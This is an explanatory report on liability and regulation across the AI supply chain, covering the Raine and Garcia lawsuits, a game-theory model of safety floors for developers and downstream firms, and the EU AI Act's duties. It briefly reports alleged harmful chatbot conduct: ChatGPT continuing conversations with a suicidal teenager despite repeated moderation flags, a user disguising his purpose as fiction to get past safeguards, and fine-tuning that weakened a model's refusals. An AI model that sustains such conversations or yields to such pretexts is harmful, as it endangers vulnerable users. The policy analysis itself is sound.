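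The 100 directions to seek help support OpenAI's defence. The family's lawyers allege that Adam was sending more than 300 messages a day in his last weeks. They accept that ChatGPT might mention help, but say that it then kept talking. Both accounts could be true, so a jury would need to see from the transcripts what came before and after each direction, and whether the same reply also contained something harmful.

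OpenAI can also point to the ban on bypassing safeguards. A user who falsely says a question is for a novel gives the model misleading context. No developer can prevent every such deception, and a model that refused all discussion of suicide would fail novelists, nurses and worried friends. If the full transcripts show that Adam repeatedly disguised his purpose, OpenAI's defence is stronger.

But the analogy with the phishing email holds only if he withheld the context. The family alleges that he told ChatGPT about his intentions and earlier attempts, and that the moderation system detected the danger. If so, the conversation contained the evidence, and a better design could have used it without requiring OpenAI to act on one ambiguous message. Hundreds of flags on the same account are strong evidence even though a single flag shows little, as with suspected propagandists.

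People also disagree about what the chatbot should do once it recognises the danger. A flat refusal may leave a person feeling rejected, while an open-ended conversation may keep them from seeking human help. The family's lawyers cite an open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell a suicidal user that it is not human and refer them to a trusted person or a crisis line. OpenAI has since stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, according to Thubron. The change shows that the decision was OpenAI's to make, though it doesn't prove that the earlier design was defective. Choosing well among these designs requires tests that no user could run.

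### When the chatbot belongs to another company

OpenAI trained GPT-4o and ran ChatGPT, so the Raines did not have to choose which company in a supply chain to sue. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is closer to the usual arrangement, in which one company supplies the technology and another offers the product. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company. She also sued Google and the two founders of Character.AI, who had earlier developed a language model at Google.

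Google did not run Character.AI, so a family seeking to hold it liable would usually have to show more than that its technology was in the product. Under the general American rule on components, a supplier is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in fitting it into a product and this made the product defective. For example, a steel company may be liable for an unsafe ladder if its steel was brittle or if its engineers helped design the rail.

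For a foundation model, the first route would cover a fault in the model that appears in every product built on it, such as a tendency to agree with whatever a distressed user says. The second would cover a developer that helped a customer tune its companion chatbot. A developer that supplied a sound model and had no part in designing the product would have a good defence. This is the closest the law on components comes to leaving safety to the downstream company, but someone must still establish that the model was sound.

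The second route may also, awkwardly, impose more liability on a developer that helps its customers test and redesign their products than on one that just sends them a licence and a list of forbidden uses, because the developer that helps takes a larger part in the result.

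## A game-theory model of rules that bind only downstream companies

In a case like *Garcia*, a court decides after the harm has occurred which company in the supply chain should have done more. A government can set minimum safety standards beforehand for the developer, the downstream company or both. It might choose the downstream company because that company knows how people will use the product. But if a developer knows its customers must meet a standard, it has less reason to do safety work itself.

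In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They concluded that a weak standard for downstream companies alone can make products less safe than no standard at all, but that well-chosen standards for both the foundation model developer and the downstream company can make products safer and both companies more profitable. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026.

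### How the game works

The game has two players, a developer and a downstream company such as the firm that builds an AI scribe. They move in a fixed order:

1. The government announces a safety floor, or minimum level of safety, for one company, both or neither.
2. The developer invests in safety and brings its AI model to level β₀.
3. The downstream company invests in turn and brings the finished product to level β₁, which can't be lower than β₀.
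4. The companies sell the product and divide the revenue.

Either company can drop out on its turn, in which case both earn nothing. Laufer and colleagues compare β₀ to a mountain base camp. The developer chooses the camp's height, and the downstream company climbs from there.

The two companies' profits are

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where

- U_G is the profit of the developer (the "generalist") and U_D that of the downstream company (the "domain specialist");
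- r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, so customers pay more for a safer product;
- δ is the developer's share of the revenue, between 0 and 1;
- c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for the developer and the downstream company.

Each company pays only for the increase in safety it contributes. Costs rise with the square of the investment, so doubling the safety work quadruples the cost. Two companies with equal costs therefore spend less to reach a given safety level if they share the work than if one does it all. The levels have no natural unit. A product at 0.5 is safer than one at 0.49, but neither number is a probability of harm.

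### What happens without a rule

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally, so δ is 0.5. The developer has to predict what the downstream company will do, so the solution starts with that company's move, which comes last.

The downstream company earns 0.5β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)². A little more safety raises revenue at a rate of 0.5 and cost at a rate of 2(β₁ − β₀). The company stops when the two rates are equal, at β₁ − β₀ = 0.25, so it adds 0.25 to the developer's safety level, β₀, whatever that level is.

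The developer knows that the downstream company will invest 0.25 in safety, so it expects to earn 0.5(β₀ + 0.25) − β₀². It stops investing when its marginal cost, 2β₀, equals its marginal gain, 0.5, so it also invests 0.25. Final safety is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

### A floor for the downstream company alone

Suppose the law requires the downstream company to bring the product to at least 0.49 but requires nothing of the developer. This rule might seem harmless, because the companies reached 0.50 without one.

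If the developer invests nothing, the downstream company has to raise safety to 0.49 on its own. It receives 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245 and spends 0.49² = 0.2401, which leaves a profit of 0.0049. It would earn zero by dropping out, so it stays in the market. It won't go beyond 0.49, because at that level further safety raises its cost at a rate of 0.98 and its revenue at a rate of only 0.5.

The developer therefore invests nothing in safety and earns 0.245, up from 0.1875. The downstream company nearly doubles its own safety work, from 0.25 to 0.49, but the developer cuts its work by slightly more, so final safety falls to 0.49. Economists call this free-riding. The companies' combined profit also falls by a third, from 0.375 to about 0.25, because one company now does all the safety work, which would be cheaper to share.

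A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a lower floor can reduce safety more. The developer gains by investing nothing when half the floor exceeds 0.1875, which means a floor above 0.375. With a floor just above that, safety falls by almost a quarter. With a floor below it, the developer keeps investing 0.25 and the rule has no effect. Laufer and colleagues call a floor weak when it is below the level the companies would reach without a rule, which here is 0.50. Only weak floors between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety, so the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026) is broader than the result.

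In the original paper's version of this example, the companies can renegotiate the revenue split after the government announces the floor. Laufer and colleagues assume the companies choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. The developer's share rises to 351/400, or about 88%, and the developer invests 0.245. Safety is still 0.49, and the downstream company's profit falls to zero. Simulations with other ways of bargaining also produced cases of backfiring.

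Laufer uses restaurants to explain the idea in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but placed no duties on their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks because the restaurants would inspect the food anyway. The comparison explains the incentive well, but a restaurant that finds bad fish can send it back, while the downstream company in the game has to make up whatever safety the developer leaves out or give up the product.

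### Floors for both companies

Suppose instead that the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1. The developer invests exactly 0.5, because anything more would raise its costs without raising the final level. The downstream company would stop at 0.75, but the law requires 1, so it also contributes 0.5. Each receives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and spends 0.5² = 0.25, for a profit of 0.25. Safety has doubled, and both companies earn more than they did without a rule.

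The two companies could not have reached this result with a simple promise. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the downstream company would earn more by breaking its promise and stopping at 0.75. Its profit would be 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.25² = 0.3125, instead of the 0.25 it would earn by keeping its promise. The developer would be left with 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5² = 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it wouldn't invest 0.5. With legal floors, each company can rely on the other to do its part, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device.

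Yildirim calls this a prisoner's dilemma, and the game does have that dilemma's central feature, since each company's self-interest leads both to a worse result. The difficulty is that the downstream company can't commit itself in advance. Yildirim's explanation is that neither side knows what the other will do, but in the game the developer correctly predicts the downstream company's choice.

The same formulas also give the results of a strict floor for the downstream company alone and of a floor for the developer alone.

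| Safety floor | Developer invests | Downstream company adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Downstream company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the downstream company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 for the downstream company | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the downstream company | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

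A strict floor for the downstream company alone produces as much safety as floors for both, so in this game, rules for downstream companies alone reduce safety only when they are weak. Under the strict floor, the developer has to invest 0.29, because with any less help the downstream company would lose money and drop out. But the developer takes all the profit, which leaves the downstream company unable to survive an unexpected cost, such as a lawsuit or another round of testing.

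### The two theorems

These examples use one set of numbers, but Laufer and colleagues also proved general results, first for safety alone and then for a game in which companies invest in both safety and performance.

The backfiring theorem for the simpler game applies whenever costs are quadratic and each company receives some of the revenue. Under those conditions, there is always a floor for the downstream company, somewhat below the no-rule level, that lowers final safety. This happens because a floor just below that level costs the developer almost no revenue but lets it save a definite amount on safety work. A floor at or above the no-rule level can't backfire, because any product the companies still sell must be at least as safe as before.

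The range of harmful floors depends on how the companies divide the revenue. In the example, the range shrinks from 0.375–0.50 to 0.475–0.50 if the developer receives only 10% of the revenue. A developer with a small share does little safety work even without a floor, so a floor cannot reduce that work by much.

When Laufer and colleagues add performance to the model, they also need to assume that neither safety work nor performance work makes the other so much more expensive that a company would invest in only one. If companies would invest only in performance if there were no rule, their safety investment is already zero, and no rule can reduce it. The theorem covers cases where the two kinds of work help each other, are independent, or interfere a little.

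They also found that a rule for the developer alone does not backfire, but a rule for both companies can if the developer's floor is too low. In the example, floors of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the product would lead the developer to cut its investment from 0.25 to 0.1, and final safety would fall to 0.45. If a government regulates both companies, it therefore has to set the developer's floor high enough to keep the developer from cutting back.

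The commitment theorem concerns safety floors slightly above what the companies would choose on their own. If each company must invest an extra ε, the developer's floor rises by ε and the finished product's floor rises by 2ε. In the safety-only game with quadratic costs and shared revenue, both companies earn more if ε is small enough, because each pays only for its own extra work but also receives a share of the revenue from the other's.

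In the example, each company's profit rises by 0.5ε − ε². The gain is largest at ε = 0.25, which gives the floors of 0.5 and 1 used above. It disappears at ε = 0.5, where the floors are 0.75 and 1.5, so strict regulation helps everyone in the game only below those levels. Stricter floors still raise safety but reduce profits. With floors above 1 and 2, both companies would lose money, so they stop making the product.

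When the model includes performance, this theorem requires that safety and performance neither interfere with each other too much nor reinforce each other too strongly. If safety work already greatly improves a product in other ways, the companies may have enough reason to invest in it, and higher safety floors may not increase their profits.

Laufer and colleagues checked these patterns by computer. They solved one version of the game for 105,651 pairs of floors, and they solved 49,686 more games in which both the floors and the revenue split varied. Both sets contained rules that lowered safety and rules that made both companies better off. These counts don't show how common either result would be in real markets, because the researchers chose the range of values.

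Laufer and colleagues suggest that the commitment effect may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. In the game, both players would pay for the right rules. Real companies can have other motives, such as wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

### How far the assumptions hold

The journal version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, describes its results as theoretical and its numerical examples as illustrations of what can happen, "not calibrated measurements of contemporary regulation". Laufer repeats in his essay that the game does not measure any existing law. The game's relevance to a real rule depends on how well its assumptions fit the market.

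In the game, safety is a single number, so 0.49 is almost as good as 0.50. But a scribe that reaches 0.49 through the downstream company's work alone may have different faults from one that both companies worked on. The downstream company can improve the note template and test for wrong drug names, but it may be unable to detect a hidden flaw in the model, such as the backdoors that worry some practitioners. If the legal test covers only what the downstream company can see, the developer can stop working on hidden flaws without making the product fail the test, and the single number will understate the damage.

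A related assumption is that downstream work can fully replace the developer's if the downstream company spends enough. Laufer himself writes that a medical software company can't easily identify weaknesses it inherits from the base model. If the law covers such a weakness and the company can't repair it, the company can't legally sell the product. The developer would lose revenue too, so it would have to keep working on the problem. In that case the game exaggerates free-riding.

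In the game, a downstream company also cannot make the model less safe. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a note that adapting a model for better performance can weaken its safety, as happened with the small Llama model fine-tuned on medical consultations. A downstream floor could prevent such damage, so the game understates the benefit of regulating downstream companies.

### More than one company of each kind

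The main results assume one developer and one downstream company. With several developers to choose from, a scribe maker whose profit fell from 0.1875 to 0.0049 would look for a safer base model elsewhere. If customers can compare models and afford to switch, a developer that cut back on safety would lose them, so assuming a single developer exaggerates how much the rules backfire.

Competition may also reduce safety by pushing firms to favor speed. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn on a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. In their model, as more firms join the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. If rivalry has the same effect in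 ordinary AI markets, it lowers the level of safety that companies reach without a rule. A given safety floor is then more likely to be above that level, where it can't backfire.

A developer usually has many customers, and a rule may apply to only some of them, such as those that sell medical products. Laufer and colleagues leave most questions about this for later work, but their formula for the developer's profit sums revenue from all customers, which allows a rough calculation. Suppose ten downstream companies use one model, with the same costs and revenue split as before. Without a rule, the developer invests 2.5 and every product reaches 2.75. If a floor of 2.7 applies to one company, the developer's best investment falls to 2.25.

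That is a cut of 10%, far less than the complete withdrawal in the one-customer example, because the developer still earns money from safety in the other nine products. The game with one downstream company therefore exaggerates how far a developer would withdraw when a rule covers few of its customers. But in this calculation the safety of the nine unregulated products also falls, from 2.75 to 2.5, while that of the regulated product falls only to 2.7. A weak rule for medical scribes could in theory make a legal or financial product built on the same model less safe.

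### Whether customers pay and companies comply

Both theorems assume that customers will pay more for safer products. Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage from its safety campaign. If customers won't pay extra for safety, companies have no commercial incentive to invest in it that a weak rule could remove. The assumption therefore exaggerates the risk that a weak rule will backfire. It also exaggerates how much the companies benefit when both have to do more for safety, because their higher profits come from customers paying for the additional safety.

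How well the assumption fits depends on the harm. A hospital might pay for an AI scribe that makes fewer errors, since its own patients and doctors would benefit. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the underlying model could help a stranger attack another company. Developers may do little about such harms without a rule, so even a modest minimum standard for developers could improve safety.

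The game also assumes that companies obey the floors. If the developer expects the downstream company to ignore the 0.49 floor half the time, it does best to invest 0.125. The finished product reaches 0.49 when the downstream company complies and 0.375 when it doesn't, an average of about 0.43. That is worse than full enforcement or no rule, so assuming full compliance understates the harm that a weak downstream rule can do.

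Poor enforcement also undermines a rule that binds both companies. With floors of 0.5 and 1, the downstream company could earn another 0.0625 by illegally stopping at 0.75. To deter this, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 0.0625. Otherwise the developer would again have no reason to expect the downstream company to meet its floor, and the game makes regulating both look better than it is.

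### When a developer hands over the work by choice

Developers could also leave safety assessment to downstream companies voluntarily, with no legal floor. Laufer and colleagues do not analyse that case, but their formulas suggest that a developer might lose money by doing this. If the developer in the example invests nothing and no law applies, the downstream company still adds only 0.25. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and the developer's profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.125. Free-riding was profitable under the 0.49 floor because the law required the downstream company to make up most of the safety that the developer stopped providing.

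A developer could try to create the same obligation by contract, requiring every company that builds on its model to reach a stated level of safety and cutting off those that fall short. With the example's numbers, the developer would earn most by demanding a level of 1.125 and investing 0.375 itself. Safety would more than double, but the downstream company would earn nothing, so it would refuse the contract if another supplier offered better terms. The indemnity in Meta's Llama licence is looser because it gives licensees a reason to be careful without requiring a particular level of safety.

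The game also combines activities that the proposal separates. A developer's investment could pay for testing a model, repairing it or watching for misuse, and all three would count towards β₀. If a developer stopped testing and spent the same money on catching abusers, its investment in the game would stay the same. A developer therefore can't use the results to decide which of these activities to keep. The results also don't cover a hospital that tests a scribe thoroughly but can't repair the faults it finds, since investment in the game always makes the product safer.

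### Choosing which company to regulate

LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide for policymakers, recommends identifying a harm as precisely as possible and finding whoever is best placed to prevent it. Laufer thinks policymakers should ask what each company needs to contribute and how a rule for one would change what the others do, rather than debate which single company is best placed.

LawAI's approach works well when only one company can prevent the harm. If a scribe puts a correct note into the wrong patient's record because of a fault in the link to the record system, the software firm has to repair the link, and the developer has no related safety work to cut back. The approach is less reliable for invented diagnoses, which the developer can reduce through training and the software firm can reduce with filters and checks. A rule that binds only the software firm could then lead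 the developer to do less, even if the firm is better placed to prevent the errors.

To find out whether this happens in practice, researchers would need to compare developers' safety work before and after a rule for downstream companies takes effect. They would need to track spending on each risk separately, because a developer might cut its work on medical errors while spending more on preventing cyberattacks. They would also have to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of changes in the models. They should look for free-riding by downstream companies too, since some of the practitioners Gao and colleagues interviewed already left safety to their model suppliers.

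## How the EU AI Act divides duties

In the game, well-chosen minimum standards for both companies made products safer, but a weak standard for the downstream company alone could make them less safe. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, places duties on companies that train general models, firms that build products on them and organisations that use those products. Three of the largest member states had wanted the companies that train the models to regulate themselves.

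### The dispute of 2023

In autumn 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament, the member states and the European Commission (the EU's executive) were working on rules that would be stricter for more powerful models. At a meeting on 9 November, some member states objected to any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

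In a joint paper, Germany, France and Italy proposed that the Act regulate applications of AI, with "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported that companies could choose whether to sign a code but would have to follow it once they signed. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first.

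Germany, France and Italy argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that they also opposed writing untested rules into law. Taylor Wessing attributes their change of position to pressure from national AI companies. Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral trained foundation models.

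The governments' first reason resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on context, and the governments' plan was much like the proposal to leave safety assessment to downstream users. Under it, a firm selling an AI scribe for a high-risk use would have had to meet the law's requirements, while the developer of the scribe's model could have declined to sign the code.

The main argument for binding developers was that a downstream firm can't meet its own duties if it doesn't understand the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this reason for the rules the EU eventually adopted. Critics also objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they followed a code. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that people would regard an Act that left out foundation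 models as a historic failure.

The Commission had meanwhile offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties for developers of all general-purpose models, with further duties for developers of the most advanced ones. The agreement included the code the three governments had wanted, but as a way for companies to show they comply with the law rather than as a replacement for it.

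### Who has which duties

The Act calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the market the model's "provider". A firm that sells a finished AI system is also called a provider, so a scribe can have one provider for its model and another for the product. The Act's term "general-purpose AI model" roughly means a foundation model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

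| Role in the Act | Who this is for an AI scribe | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | The developer | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data (Article 53) |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The developer, if the model is advanced enough | Also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack (Article 55) |
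| Provider of a high-risk system | The software firm, if the scribe is high-risk | Manage risks, test the product, keep records and have it assessed before sale (mainly Articles 9–17 and 43) |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The hospital | Follow the instructions, supervise and monitor the system, and report problems (Article 26) |

Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models as posing them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Commission's examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

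The distinction between the two groups of developers matters more for the proposal than the distinction between models and products. A developer whose model isn't classed as posing systemic risk has to record how it tested the model, but Article 53 doesn't list safety tests the model must pass or require the developer to monitor users or ban abusers. The developer can therefore leave most safety assessment to others and do little about misuse. If the model is classed as posing systemic risk, the developer must both assess safety and address misuse, because Article 55 requires it to test for and reduce systemic risks, many of which involve misuse.

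The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025, details the Act's duties in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to write a risk policy, give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release and, with some exceptions, have outside evaluators test the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

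### What the developer must tell the software firm

England is outside the EU, so suppose that a hospital in Dublin buys the scribe. The scribe's developer has to give the software firm enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet its own legal duties. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum. It includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of product that can use it;
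- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the longest input it can take;
- the tools and instructions needed to build it into a product;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected them.

Some of this information is directly useful. For example, if a consultation is longer than the model's maximum input, the firm knows that it has to split the transcript. The developer must also keep the information up to date. This should help with the unannounced model updates that practitioners complained about to Gao and colleagues, though Annex XII doesn't require advance notice.

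The list leaves out the results of the developer's tests. Those go in separate documents under Article 53(1)(a), which the AI Office and national authorities can request. The software firm could argue that it can't understand the model's limits without the results, but the Act doesn't clearly entitle it to them. McDermid and colleagues wanted to be able to trace a weakness in the model to an error on the ward, and that therefore still depends partly on what the developer volunteers.

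Since 31 July 2026, the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has let the firm complain if the developer breaks these rules. The firm has to identify itself and explain the suspected breach. The Commission promises to keep complaints confidential, but a small firm may hesitate to accuse the only company that can supply its model. The hospital can't use this channel unless it has built a system of its own.

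Speech recognition is one of two parts of the scribe's supply chain that can fall outside Article 53(1)(b), which requires developers of general-purpose models to inform downstream firms. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech. It passes the computing threshold but isn't general-purpose, because it does only one kind of task. Such a model may cause the scribe to mishear a drug name. If the scribe is high-risk, Article 25(4) requires the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access that the firm needs. Otherwise, what the firm receives depends on what the supplier is willing to put in the contract.

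The other gap concerns free, open-source models without systemic risk. Their developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream firms if they meet conditions that include publishing the weights and not charging for the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption is based on the reasoning that openness already makes such models transparent, but downstream firms can't tell from the weights which safety tests the developer ran. The firms that use small open models may also be the least able to run their own tests.

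### What the software firm and the hospital must do

The software firm's duties depend on whether the scribe is a high-risk system. Under Article 6(1) of the Act as passed in 2024, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose. A tool that only transcribes speech probably isn't a medical device, one that suggests diagnoses probably is, and a scribe that writes summaries is harder to classify.

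If the scribe is high-risk, the firm has to identify foreseeable risks to health and safety, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse (Article 9). It must therefore consider doctors who sign drafts without reading them, even if the contract forbids this. Before selling the scribe, the firm has to test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. It also has to state the scribe's accuracy in the instructions (Article 15) and design the scribe so that the people supervising it can resist trusting it too much (Article 14). The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate, so the firm still has to decide how many wrong doses in 10,000 notes would be too many.

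The hospital must use the scribe as instructed and assign trained people with the authority to act to supervise it. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, monitor the tool and tell the firm about risks it finds. If the hospital has reason to think the scribe is dangerous, it must stop using it. These duties resemble NHS England's requirements for hospitals. The doctor has no separate duty to assess the product, so the Act doesn't leave safety with the end user.

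If the scribe isn't high-risk, these articles don't apply. The developer may then have to send information about the model to a software firm that has no duty under the Act to test its product for wrong drug names. Other laws, such as those on data protection and medical negligence, still apply. But the Act transfers assessment downstream only for products it classifies as high-risk, and an invented diagnosis can harm a patient whether or not the scribe is in that class.

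If the hospital configures a scribe that was meant only for transcription to suggest diagnoses, it may turn the tool into a high-risk system and become its provider under Article 25. The hospital would then have to do the testing it had expected from its supplier. A developer that sells its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has the duties for both the model and the product.

### How a developer can exclude the EU

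A developer outside the EU can avoid being its model's provider by clearly forbidding the model's distribution and use in the EU, including in products meant for sale there. If a software firm obtains such a model in the United States, builds a scribe on it and sells the scribe in Dublin anyway, the firm becomes the provider of both the model and the product under the Commission's guidelines.

The firm would have to document training it didn't carry out and summarise data it has never seen. If the model had systemic risk, the firm would also have to do the testing required by Article 55. The rule gives the firm a strong reason to choose another model. As with the acceptable use policy in the *Raine* case, a contract term affects who bears the duty, but here the firm can buy from someone else.

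### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

A software firm may also fine-tune a model on medical consultations. The Act doesn't specify when this makes the firm the provider of a new model. In its guidelines, the Commission says it does so only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it compares the computing used for the modification with the computing used to train the original:

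computing for the modification > ⅓ × computing for the original training.

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the line is 10²⁵. A fine-tune that takes 10²¹ operations is 10,000 times below it.

A firm that doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the developer used must instead use a third of a general threshold. That threshold is the Act's 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and the 10²³ operations in the Commission's guidelines for any other model.

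| Original model | Line for becoming a provider (operations) | How far below the line a fine-tune of 10²¹ is |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the firm knows this | 10²⁵ | 10,000 times |
| Systemic risk, training computing unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 3,300 times |
| No systemic risk, training computing unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | about 33 times |

A firm would need to train a model on roughly 17 billion consultations to reach the first threshold, 10²⁵ operations. This estimate assumes that the model has 100 billion parameters and reads each consultation once, and that each consultation has 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning on 8,000 consultations would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one two-millionth of the threshold.

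In the *SafeTune* experiment, that many consultations were enough to weaken a small Llama model's refusals. A larger model's refusals might weaken less, but the comparison shows that the test is weak because it measures how much work went into a modification, and a little work can undo a lot of safety training.

The Commission uses a relative test because fine-tuning a large model takes more computing than fine-tuning a small one on the same data, so a fixed limit would treat the two differently. The test measures computing because that is easier to estimate than a change in risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the threshold now and expects more to do so as firms use more computing. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a modification below the threshold had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines don't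 bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

A firm that modifies a model enough to count as a provider has to document only its modification and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the firm must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55. It can also be hard to decide who made the modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, the Commission thinks control of the weights may be an important factor, which could leave the developer responsible.

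### Closing the gap left by modified models

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examined this gap in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a few months before the Commission published its test. They define a "downstream developer" as anyone who modifies another company's foundation model, which excludes firms that use a model unchanged. These changes can raise the risk by making a model more capable or weakening its safeguards, even if the downstream developer intends neither.

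Neither the developer of a model nor a firm that modifies it can deal alone with every risk the modification creates. The firm may know too little about the original model to find the dangers its changes have created, and the developer can't predict every modification. The paper considers three policies.

Governments could require those who modify models to test the modified versions for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. This puts the duty on whoever made the change, but many parties modify models, from individuals to large corporations, and their number is growing. A rule that suits a corporation could stop a small firm from adapting models at all, so Williams and colleagues would cover only modifiers likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

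Governments could instead require the original developer to guard against harmful modifications, for instance by limiting which ones customers can make. Far fewer companies would have to comply, and they have more money and expertise. But developers would fail to prevent some harmful modifications, and the regulator might then be unable to act against the firm that made them. Developers might also ban harmless modifications to protect themselves. The policy suits closed models better than open-weight ones, because a developer that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the training data and test the result.

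The lightest policy would be to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies to those who modify models. This would keep regulation narrow but might not reduce the risk enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both original and downstream developers now, and rules for original developers that include some duty to reduce the risk from modifications. They also recommend that governments monitor downstream developers and be ready to regulate a limited group of them if those developers can still raise the risk too far. Regulating original developers first makes sense for severe misuse, where one modified model could do great harm and the original developer is best equipped to make modification harder. It helps less with ordinary errors. If a fine-tuned scribe starts confusing the order of events, the firm that tuned it needs to test it, but the Act requires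 this only if the scribe is high-risk.

### Enforcement begins with developers

Different parts of the Act apply at different times.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
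| 2 August 2027 | End of the transition period for models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the last two dates. A scribe that is high-risk because it is a medical device would fall under the 2028 date. For about two years, the developer of its model has duties that the Commission can enforce, while the software firm and the hospital do not yet have duties under the high-risk rules. This is the reverse of the downstream-only rule that can backfire in the game. But it also means that hospitals can't rely on the Act during that time to make suppliers test their scribes.

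The Commission can demand documents from developers, examine a model itself and require a company to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a spokesman said on 11 September 2026 (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A recall couldn't reach copies of an open-weight model that had already been downloaded.

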